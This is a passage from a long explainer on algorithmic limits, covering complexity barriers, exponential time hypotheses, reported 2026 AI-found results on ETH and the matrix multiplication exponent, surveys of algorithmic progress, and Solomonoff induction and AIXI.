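**Algebrization** extends the first barrier to proofs that it didn't cover. Around 1990, researchers proved theorems that do not relativize by turning logical formulas into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A program can then evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, which reveals more about the formula. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that these techniques can't settle whether P equals NP on their own either. They let programs also query a polynomial version of the oracle, which kept the newer proofs valid, and again found some oracles with which P equals NP and others with which the two differ.

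All three barriers limit proof methods and are compatible with either answer. At least one approach avoids them. In 2010, Williams proved a new circuit lower bound by first designing an algorithm. He showed that if a program can test the satisfiability of a certain kind of circuit even slightly faster than exhaustive search, then some problem with exponentially long solutions has no small circuits of that kind.

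### Lower bounds that rest on a hypothesis

Because unconditional lower bounds are so hard to prove, researchers turned to conditional ones, which hold if some hypothesis is true. Many of these rely on hypotheses about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. Each clause joins at most k variables or their negations with "or".

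In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2ᶜⁿ steps, ignoring a factor that is polynomial in the length of the formula. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) makes the stronger claim that, once clauses are long, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. More exactly, no single ε > 0 lets k-SAT be solved in about 2 to the power of (1 − ε)n steps for every k.

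Edit distance shows how a conditional bound works. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, so it is 3 for "kitten" and "sitting". The textbook algorithm fills in a table with a cell for every pair of positions, which takes about n² steps for two strings of length n. *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015) notes that decades of work had improved on this only by a factor of about log² n. Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, offered an explanation: an algorithm that took n¹·⁹ steps, or any other fixed power below 2, would refute SETH. In outline, their reduction works like this:

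1. Take a formula with N variables and M clauses, and split the variables into two halves. Each half has √(2ᴺ) partial assignments.
2. For each partial assignment, write a row of M bits, one per clause, with 0 if the partial assignment already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some row from the first half and some row from the second never have a 1 in the same position.
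3. Translate each row into a short string, designed so that two strings are slightly closer in edit distance if their rows never share a 1.
4. Join the strings from each half into one long string, with padding between them. The edit distance between the two long strings falls below a known threshold exactly when a suitable pair of rows exists.

The long strings have length about √(2ᴺ) times a polynomial in M. The textbook algorithm takes about 2ᴺ steps to compare them, which is no better than trying every assignment. An algorithm that compared strings of length n in n¹·⁹ steps would need only about 2⁰·⁹⁵ᴺ steps, and SETH rules that out.

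*Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (2015) extended the result to strings of zeros and ones. It described SETH as unlikely to be false, given the lack of progress toward refuting it in previous decades.

### October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, and a few hours later Anthropic published a separate refutation. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that both companies say an internal model found the result on 16 October. OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of formulas whose clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k, so it would refute SETH as well as ETH.

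The algorithms' running times are only just below exponential. Aaronson (2026) describes the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exponential in n/√(log n), and Anthropic's has an additional factor of log log n in the exponent. These bounds contradict ETH because √(log n) eventually exceeds any constant, but √(log n) grows so slowly that the algorithms are of no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates, in a simplified model of the running time, that algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the around 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

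Both papers come with Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean version proves a time bound slightly weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expected the proof to survive, but noted that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise a review, though Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should treat their participation as certification.

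Other researchers now mostly study the consequences. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat ETH as false and propose to rebuild hundreds of conditional results on a weaker hypothesis. This hypothesis rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are far too slow to refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* replaces ETH with a different type of assumption.

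If the refutations hold, some other problems get faster algorithms, including the independent set problem, which asks for a large set of points in a network with no two directly linked. The refutations would not give faster algorithms for every problem that researchers had compared with 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points to problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural encoding of connectedness takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new time bounds are no longer below exponential in n.

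Edit distance does not get faster either. The reduction turns a fast algorithm for edit distance into a fast one for satisfiability, but not the reverse. Researchers have lost at least part of their main reason to believe that n² is close to optimal. Backurs and Indyk's reduction allows clauses of any length, whereas the published algorithm needs a fixed limit, so a much faster algorithm for edit distance would still be a new discovery about satisfiability. *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* also derives the hardness of edit distance from that of satisfiability for branching programs, which can express more than short clauses can.

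Refuting SETH would itself prove a lower bound, through the same kind of link between algorithms and circuits that Williams used in 2010. As that paper notes, it would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with the help of a satisfiability oracle cannot be solved by any linear-size circuit with a certain restricted wiring pattern.

Two more standard hypotheses had failed three weeks earlier. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Researchers had conjectured that the best possible exponents in the running times were 2 for the first problem and 3 for the second. On 5 October Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman posted algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995, and Aaronson reports that an Anthropic model supplied the crucial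 idea. For a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if the constant factors are equal. Conditional lower bounds built on these hypotheses had ruled out any saving of this form.

### Time and memory

Williams had already overturned an older expectation about memory without the help of AI. A computation of t steps never needs more than about t memory cells, since it cannot write to more than that. In the 1970s John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this bound to t/log t for Turing machines with several tapes, and for fifty years nobody did substantially better. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Williams proved that about √(t log t) cells are enough. For t = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, this is about 6 million cells instead of 25 billion.

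His method divides the t steps into blocks of b steps each. In b steps a machine can change only a small part of its tapes, so about b cells can hold the result of a block. Each result depends on at most five others. These dependencies form a tree with the final result at the root and the starting state at the leaves, and its height is about t/b. The obvious way to evaluate the tree keeps one result in memory for every level, which takes about b × t/b = t cells and so saves no memory. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to reuse the same cells at every level, even while they hold other data, and restore that data afterwards. Their method needs only about b + (t/b) log b cells. Setting b to √(t log t) makes the two terms about equal, so the simulation needs only about √(t log t) cells. It takes a great deal of time, however, because it calculates the same results many times.

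This algorithm also implies that some problems a program can solve with about n memory cells need nearly n² steps on these machines. By the hierarchy theorem for memory, some of the problems solvable with about n cells need nearly that many. If a machine could solve one of them in much less than n² steps, Williams's simulation would solve it with fewer cells than the theorem allows.

### Other bounds from AI systems

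OpenAI's models have raised several lower bounds for restricted kinds of computation. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for each result. One result concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. An arithmetic formula can add and multiply but cannot reuse an intermediate result, and any such formula for the permanent must have size at least of order n⁴/log n. The matrix has n² entries, so this bound is nearly the square of the input size, while every known formula is exponentially large.

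The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October include a lower bound for circuits with only three layers of gates, where each gate may take any number of inputs. The previous record for a specific function was about 2 to the power of 1.282√n. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes a problem in P for which OpenAI's model proved that 1.282 can be replaced by any constant, however large, and says the result has a Lean proof. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that a human researcher, Chukhin, extracted a stronger bound from the argument and then improved it. A bound whose exponent grows faster than n/log log n would imply a superlinear bound for a much broader class of circuits. For n = 1,000,000, √n is 1,000 and n/log log n is about 230,000.

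The release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns equations with two variables each. It implies that, if P differs from NP, then for many optimisation problems no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than known algorithms do. With the conjecture proved, these limits would depend only on P differing from NP. The proof has a Lean certificate, and by the end of October Khot, Dana Moshkovitz and several colleagues had studied it closely enough for Moshkovitz to lecture on it.

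Many of the manuscripts do not have Lean proofs. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi (2026) counts three withdrawals, all from this group. OpenAI claimed in its November paper to have found the best possible growth rate for the running time of matrix multiplication, and to have proved that no algorithm can beat it.

The October release did not include a proof that P differs from NP, or even a proof of the much weaker statement that some problem whose solutions take exponential time to check has no polynomial-size circuits. Aaronson is sure that proofs were attempted.

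## How close have well-studied problems come to their limits?

Because lower bounds are so hard to prove, the record of past improvement is often the only evidence of how much more efficient the algorithms for a problem could become. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training a language model, has one of the longest records. If OpenAI's proofs from October and November 2026 are correct, researchers now know the slowest rate at which the number of operations it requires can grow with matrix size, and most of them had expected a different rate.

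### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, take a row of the left matrix and a column of the right one, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the results. If the left matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the right one has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the four entries of the product are ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. This takes eight multiplications, or 2³, and as Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, points out, the same procedure takes n³ for n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

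- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The entries of the product are P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, P₃ + P₅, P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. For example, P₃ + P₅ expands to af − ah + ah + bh, which simplifies to af + bh. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six multiplications are never enough.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worth using on single numbers. But the formulas never swap the order of two factors, so the letters can also stand for matrices, which take much less work to add than to multiply. To multiply two n × n matrices, the method splits each into four blocks and applies the formulas, which leaves seven multiplications of n/2 × n/2 matrices. It then handles each of those the same way. If n = 2ᵏ, the blocks are single numbers after k rounds, and the total is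 7ᵏ multiplications. Since k = log₂ n, this equals n to the power of log₂ 7, or about n²·⁸⁰⁷. For n = 1,024, it is 282 million multiplications instead of 1,074 million.

In Strassen's method, the number of additions grows at the same rate as the number of multiplications. Counting all operations, the full recursion takes 7n²·⁸⁰⁷ − 6n² and the ordinary method takes 2n³ − n². The ordinary method still uses fewer operations at n = 512, but Strassen's uses 8 per cent fewer at n = 1,024. A program that applies Strassen's formulas once and then multiplies the blocks in the ordinary way saves operations from n = 16, although on real hardware it saves time only for larger matrices because moving data also takes time.

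Any scheme that multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications can be applied recursively in the same way, which gives an exponent of log r / log v. Researchers write ω for the lowest exponent that algorithms can reach or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. Many hoped it was exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021).

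### A long plateau

| Year | Upper bound on ω | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Laser method |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | Laser method, new starting formula |
| 2012 | 2.37288 | Refinement |
| 2014 | 2.37287 | Refinement |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | Refinement |
| 2022 | 2.371866 | Refinement |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Refinement |
| October 2026 | 2.371159 | Refinement |
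| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's proof |

Strassen's laser method starts from a formula that uses few multiplications to compute many small, overlapping matrix products. It raises the formula to a high power, then deletes terms until only separate matrix products remain. According to *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2020), every fast algorithm since 1986 had applied this method to one family of starting formulas, introduced by Don Coppersmith and Winograd. The refinements in the table lowered the exponent by about 0.004 in 36 years. For matrices with a million rows, that reduces the number of operations by about 6 per cent if constant factors stay the same.

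In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that one way of analysing the Coppersmith–Winograd formulas could not bring the exponent below 2.3725. Duan, Wu and Zhou (2022), in *Faster Matrix Multiplication via Asymmetric Hashing*, got below it by analysing the same formulas differently. The 2015 paper also gave a limit of 2.3078 for a much broader version of the laser method, and refinements had plateaued well above even that limit.

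The latest gains in matrix multiplication came partly from better numerical optimisation. *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first lowered the bound on the exponent to 2.371339, and its revised version combines the method with another group's optimisation to reach 2.371177. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered this by less than 0.00002.

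### What the laser method had missed

Strassen's 1987 bound uses a cheap way to calculate sums of the form x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Take a very small number λ and multiply out

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ.

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves the required sum, plus an error that vanishes as λ shrinks. This takes one multiplication for each i and one for x₀y₀, so three sums need four multiplications instead of six.

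Three sums of two products each look like a row of two entries multiplied by a 2 × 3 matrix. If they were, recursion would give an exponent of 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.32. (For Strassen's first scheme, the same rule gives 3 log 7 / log 8, which is again log₂ 7.) But the row would have to be (x₀, y₀), with one entry from the left factor and one from the right. This would work if the entries were numbers, but they have to stand for matrices, so xᵢy₀ and y₀xᵢ are different products. The laser method avoided this problem by deleting terms, which raised the exponent to 2.479.

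OpenAI's preprints resolve the conflict with less loss. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, isolates the method as an "untwisting lemma" and applies it once to Strassen's 1987 formula. This gives a bound of 2.322 on the exponent, lower than any achieved with the laser method in nearly four decades.

For its best bound, OpenAI used a different starting point, the multiplication of polynomials. To multiply p + qt by r + st, it is enough to calculate pr, qs and (p + q)(r + s), since subtracting the first two from the third gives the middle coefficient. In general, polynomials with a and b coefficients need only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, describe two ways to convert such products into others:

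1. Two products of a polynomial f with polynomials of b coefficients can be exchanged for one with b + 1 coefficients and one with b − 1.
2. A product of f with a long polynomial yields three shorter products. Two come from its lowest and highest coefficients, and a third fits into the middle.

Repeating these conversions reduces the polynomials to single coefficients. Multiplying by a single coefficient is already a small matrix product, and the untwisting step combines these small products into large ones. The resulting exponent is 9/4, or 2.25.

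Researchers have since reproved this bound in several ways. Amanov and colleagues extended it from complex numbers to every field (any number system with the four usual operations). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derives it with an older tool from the laser method. Amanov and colleagues also settled some rectangular cases. Multiplying an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix takes n⁴ operations, up to an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. No algorithm can have a lower exponent, because the product has n⁴ entries.

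### A claimed lower bound

Until November 2026, the best lower bounds for multiplying square matrices were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², which allowed an exponent of 2. OpenAI's paper of 24 November, which also contains the element distinctness bound, claims that the exponent, ω, is exactly 9/4 over every field. The proof assumes an algorithm with a lower exponent and uses it to compress networks that test for distinctness. Repeated compression would make the networks smaller than a separate lower bound allows. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP.

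The evidence for this claim is weaker than for the upper bound, but still substantial. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that three proof checkers accepted the version for algorithms without division, in an audit that Carlos Toledo organised with AI assistance. That restriction matters little, because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. But Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found no public assessment by a specialist as of 30 November. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had claimed in September that ω is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim, but Kasanmascheff reports machine checks only for OpenAI's.

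OpenAI's paper also gives a lower bound of half of n²·²⁵ multiplications or divisions for multiplying two n × n matrices, for every n. OpenAI has not formalised this part, and *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) assumes a related fixed-size bound from the paper. For 2 × 2 matrices, the formula gives a lower bound of only 3, well below the true minimum of 7.

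Before the lower bound appeared, Amanov and colleagues had proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's upper bound could not yield anything below 9/4. A similar proof in 2015 had set a limit of 2.3725, which researchers later overcame by changing the analysis. If OpenAI is right, no algorithm can get below 9/4. Because both proofs covered only particular methods, neither showed whether its limit could be overcome.

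### Algorithms that are too slow to use

The methods with record exponents are useless for matrices of practical size. Their proofs take higher and higher powers of a starting formula, and the overhead becomes negligible only when the powers, and therefore the matrices, are enormous. *What the Machine Invented* notes that OpenAI's original argument for 9/4 does not construct the algorithm or give a matrix size at which it would be competitive. Rafael Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) does construct one, with block schemes whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4.

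A method with exponent 2.25 and a constant factor 10¹⁰ times Strassen's would be faster than Strassen's only for matrices with more than about 10¹⁸ rows. A matrix that large would have about 10³⁶ entries to store. Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms.

The small schemes that programmers could use have improved much less. Applying Strassen's formulas twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for schemes by playing a single-player game, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) compares to solving a Rubik's Cube in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only for arithmetic with the numbers 0 and 1 in which 1 + 1 = 0. A week later, two researchers in Linz claimed to have beaten one of AlphaTensor's records by one step,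 according to Lifeboat Foundation's *DeepMind breaks 50-year math record using AI*. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an automatic test scores the results, found a scheme with 48 multiplications for complex numbers. Used recursively, this scheme has an exponent of about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's.

For 3 × 3 matrices, Julian Laderman found a scheme with 23 multiplications in 1976, and nobody has found one with 22. A scheme with 22 would give an exponent of 2.814, which is still worse than Strassen's, so beating Strassen's exponent would require 21. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites a proof from October 2026 that at least 21 are necessary over every field, and another that 23 are necessary in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, which makes Laderman's count optimal there. Over other fields, the minimum is 21,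 22 or 23.

A scheme can also improve without using fewer multiplications. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) starts from a known scheme for 6 × 6 matrices and rearranges its recursion so that some of the smaller products form a 2 × 2 matrix product, to which Strassen's formulas apply. This lowers the exponent from 2.8075 to 2.8019.

### Other plateaus

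Edsger Dijkstra's method from 1959 finds the shortest routes from one starting point to every junction in a road network. It repeatedly picks the unvisited junction nearest the start, so it visits the junctions in order of distance. Sorting n junctions takes about n log n comparisons, and for decades this "sorting barrier" appeared to apply to finding shortest routes as well. In *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025), Ran Duan and four colleagues gave an algorithm that takes about m(log n)^(2/3) steps, where m is the number of road sections. When m is roughly proportional to n, as in most road networks, this grows more slowly than n log n. The bound on sorting still holds, but it doesn't limit the new algorithm, which finds all the distances without fully sorting the junctions.

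The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N samples down into its frequencies, had needed about N log N operations since the 1960s, and that count seemed hard to beat. In November 2026, OpenAI claimed that the log N factor can be replaced by log N raised to any power above 1/2, and that no exact linear circuit can use fewer than a constant times N√(log N) gates. For a million samples, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI has formalised both bounds in Lean. The problem is almost solved, because the factor separating the two bounds grows more slowly than any power of log N.

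Some plateaus, however, do turn out to be limits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. Helsgaun's tour was already the shortest possible, but proving this took until May 2004 and about 85 years of processor time, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts.

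### Surveys of many problems

Individual stories can mislead because people tend to retell the dramatic ones. To cover the field systematically, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each solving one problem, and compared the gains in running time with those from faster processors. According to their early draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, they included only exact algorithms guaranteed to find the right answer.

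About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent, or about 16 families, had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of families, depending on the exact size, had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from hardware.

The maximum subarray problem, one of the extreme cases, is to find the run of consecutive entries with the largest total in a list of gains and losses. For a list of n entries, adding up every possible run from scratch takes about n³ steps. A single pass of about n steps is enough, because the best run ending at a given entry is either that entry alone or that entry added to the best run ending just before it. For a million entries this is a trillionfold improvement, compared with about 30,000-fold from hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing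 Community Consortium (2024). Any correct algorithm has to read all n entries, so further improvement can be at most a constant factor.

The survey's improvement rates do not show how many families have reached such an optimum, since a family can also go without improvement because nobody has found a better algorithm.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked at performance in practice instead of proved running times. It covered satisfiability programs, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, linear programming and scheduling, and machine learning. The data were noisy, but gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, and they mostly accumulated smoothly. Grace chose fields with available records, so the six may not represent computing as a whole.

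It is unclear why software gains should resemble hardware gains. Robin Hanson suggested on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that researchers always have many ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If so, algorithmic progress could slow for lack of computing power long before it reached any limit.

### Implications for AI

How quickly algorithms for a problem have improved is a poor guide to how much they can still improve. Algorithms for maximum subarray improved enormously and then stopped for good, while the best known exponent for matrix multiplication hardly changed for 36 years and then fell by more in a month than in the previous three decades. Several years without better training methods would therefore be weak evidence of a ceiling on AI, especially if researchers had spent those years refining a single design, as they did with the laser method. Rapid progress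 would be equally weak evidence that a ceiling was far away.

The proportions that Sherry and Thompson found don't apply directly to AI either, because the problems they studied have exact answers and training a model does not. A proof that ω is 9/4 also wouldn't give a useful lower bound on the computation needed for training. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns each, the ordinary method uses 10¹² multiplications and OpenAI's claimed minimum is about 5 × 10⁸, so the proof would not rule out a reduction by a factor of up to about 2,000. The theorem also covers only exact products of arbitrary matrices. Developers can use smaller matrices, fill them mostly with zeros, accept rounding errors or choose a model design that multiplies fewer matrices. To constrain AI, a lower bound would have to apply to learning itself, whatever operations the learner used.

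## Is there a best possible learner?

Sorting and matrix multiplication have one correct output for each input, but a learner has to predict cases it has not seen, and its data never strictly determine the right prediction. The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out a best learner. Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s, nevertheless comes close to being one, although no computer can run it.

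### No free lunch

Suppose two learners are trained on three edible mushrooms, A, B and C, and then have to classify D and E. One predicts that new mushrooms will be like those in its training data, and the other predicts the opposite. The table shows how many of D and E each learner would classify correctly.

| Truth about D and E | "Same as before" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible | 2 | 0 |
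| Only D edible | 1 | 1 |
| Only E edible | 1 | 1 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Any other method, including random guessing, also averages one, because each unseen mushroom is edible in exactly half of the cases. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if every labelling of the unseen examples is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on them, however much data and computation they use.

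The usual reply is that real data do not come from such a uniform distribution, because almost every labelling drawn from it is noise. The labels of 1,000 cases form a string of 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one labelling in 2¹⁰⁰ can be compressed to under 900 bits. If real data came from this distribution, whether a mushroom was edible would have nothing to do with its species.

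Real datasets are far more regular. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues showed that neural networks designed for one field, such as images, can compress datasets from apparently unrelated fields, which would be almost impossible if the labels were uniformly random. They also found that language models tend to generate simple sequences even before training, so their built-in bias partly matches the regularity of the data. It is harder to say how regular the world as a whole is, because researchers mostly collect data in which they expect to find a pattern.

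### Solomonoff induction

A best learner might therefore exist relative to some assumption about which patterns are likely. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a very weak assumption, that some computer program generates the data. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace his method to two older principles. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised keeping only the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps them all but gives simpler ones more weight. It predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that any problem of learning from data can be put in this form. For a sequence of bits, it works as follows:

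1. Choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Write the programs in bits, so that no program is the beginning of another.
2. Give each program of length l a weight of 2⁻ˡ.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the observed data.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that continue with 0, do the same for those that continue with 1, and predict the two bits in proportion to these totals.

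Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only three programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, so it continues with 0. The other two, of 15 and 20 bits, continue with 1. The three programs' weights are in the ratio 1,024 : 32 : 1, so the method gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,057, or about 97 per cent. If the next bit is 1, the 10-bit program no longer fits the data, and the method predicts from the other two.

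The weight of a program of l bits is 2⁻ˡ, the chance of producing that program by flipping coins. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) accordingly defines Solomonoff's prior probability of a string as the probability that the machine's output begins with that string when its input is random bits. A program can also use some of those bits to make random choices, so the mixture covers partly random sources such as a loaded die.

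### The guarantee

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let K be the complexity of the true source, meaning the length of the shortest program that generates data with the right probabilities. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state the classic guarantee for Solomonoff's method:

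expected total squared error ≤ ½ ln 2 × K + c

The error at each step is the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 0. The total covers infinitely many steps, and c is a constant that does not depend on the source. The main idea of the proof is short:

1. The mixture contains the true source with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so it gives every sequence at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the sequence's true probability.
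2. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most about K bits, however long the sequence is.
3. A squared error of e at one step adds at least 2e/ln 2 bits, on average, to the loss. K bits of extra loss therefore allow a total squared error of at most about 0.35K.

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, plus the constant. An error of 0.1 in a probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the method can make errors that large at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, even if the sequence never ends. Any randomness in the source itself still adds to the method's loss, and that part corresponds to the irreducible loss in a scaling law.

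This argument also holds if we replace the true source with any computable predictor, including one nobody has invented yet. If a million-bit program can describe the predictor, its total loss on any sequence is at most about a million bits lower than that of Solomonoff's method. On a billion-bit sequence, that advantage averages at most about 0.001 bits per bit of data.

A counting argument like the one for sorting shows that no method can have a much better guarantee. Consider the 2ᵏ sequences that begin with any k bits and continue with zeros forever. Each has a complexity at most slightly above k. Any predictor must divide its probability among these sequences, so it gives at least one a probability of 2⁻ᵏ or less and loses at least k bits on it. In this sense, Solomonoff's method is the best possible learner up to an additive constant, if data are the only resource that counts.

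### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the method to an agent that acts to earn rewards. It weights every environment that a program can describe by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the environment's complexity. At each step, AIXI uses this weighted mixture to predict the rewards of each possible plan. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again.

Acting is harder than predicting because an agent's choices determine what it learns. A predictor sees what happens next whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If AIXI gives a lot of weight to worlds in which opening a certain door ends all rewards, it may never open the door and never find out that it is harmless. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its initial weights, so its behaviour may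 never become optimal, even with unlimited experience.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration that aim only at gaining information. In every environment of a very broad class, the average value of its policy converges to that of the best policy. This guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's because it doesn't limit how much the agent loses while learning. Exploring every option may also lead an agent to take a dangerous one.

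### Why nobody can run it

Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff's method. If such a program existed, another program could use it to generate a sequence in which the next bit is 0 whenever the method gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and is 1 otherwise. The method would then never give the actual next bit a probability of more than 1/2, so it would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But the program that generates the sequence has a fixed length l, so Solomonoff's method always gives those bits a probability of at least 2⁻ˡ. These two limits contradict each other when t is greater than l.

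A computer can still approximate the prior from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight once its output matches the data. The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a short program that has produced nothing so far might later output the data.

Every predictor that a computer can run, whether or not it imitates Solomonoff's, has a hostile sequence. This computable sequence keeps the predictor at or below even odds forever, while another program predicts it perfectly. So no computable learner does well on every computable source. However, generating the hostile sequence takes about as much computation as running the predictor it defeats, and most processes that people want to predict are unlikely to work against a predictor in this way.

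The method also depends on the choice of universal machine, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one is right. A program for one machine runs on another if an interpreter is added, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer of the two interpreters. A few hundred bits would make little difference over a trillion bits of data. With little data, however, the choice of machine can determine the prediction, because someone could design a machine on which a bizarre theory has a one-bit program.

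Hutter's AIXItl makes the method computable by considering only agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per decision. It does at least as well as any of these agents that provably never overestimates its own future reward. However, it needs on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per decision, and the factor of 2ˡ makes it as impractical as Levin search.

### Learning when nature has limited time

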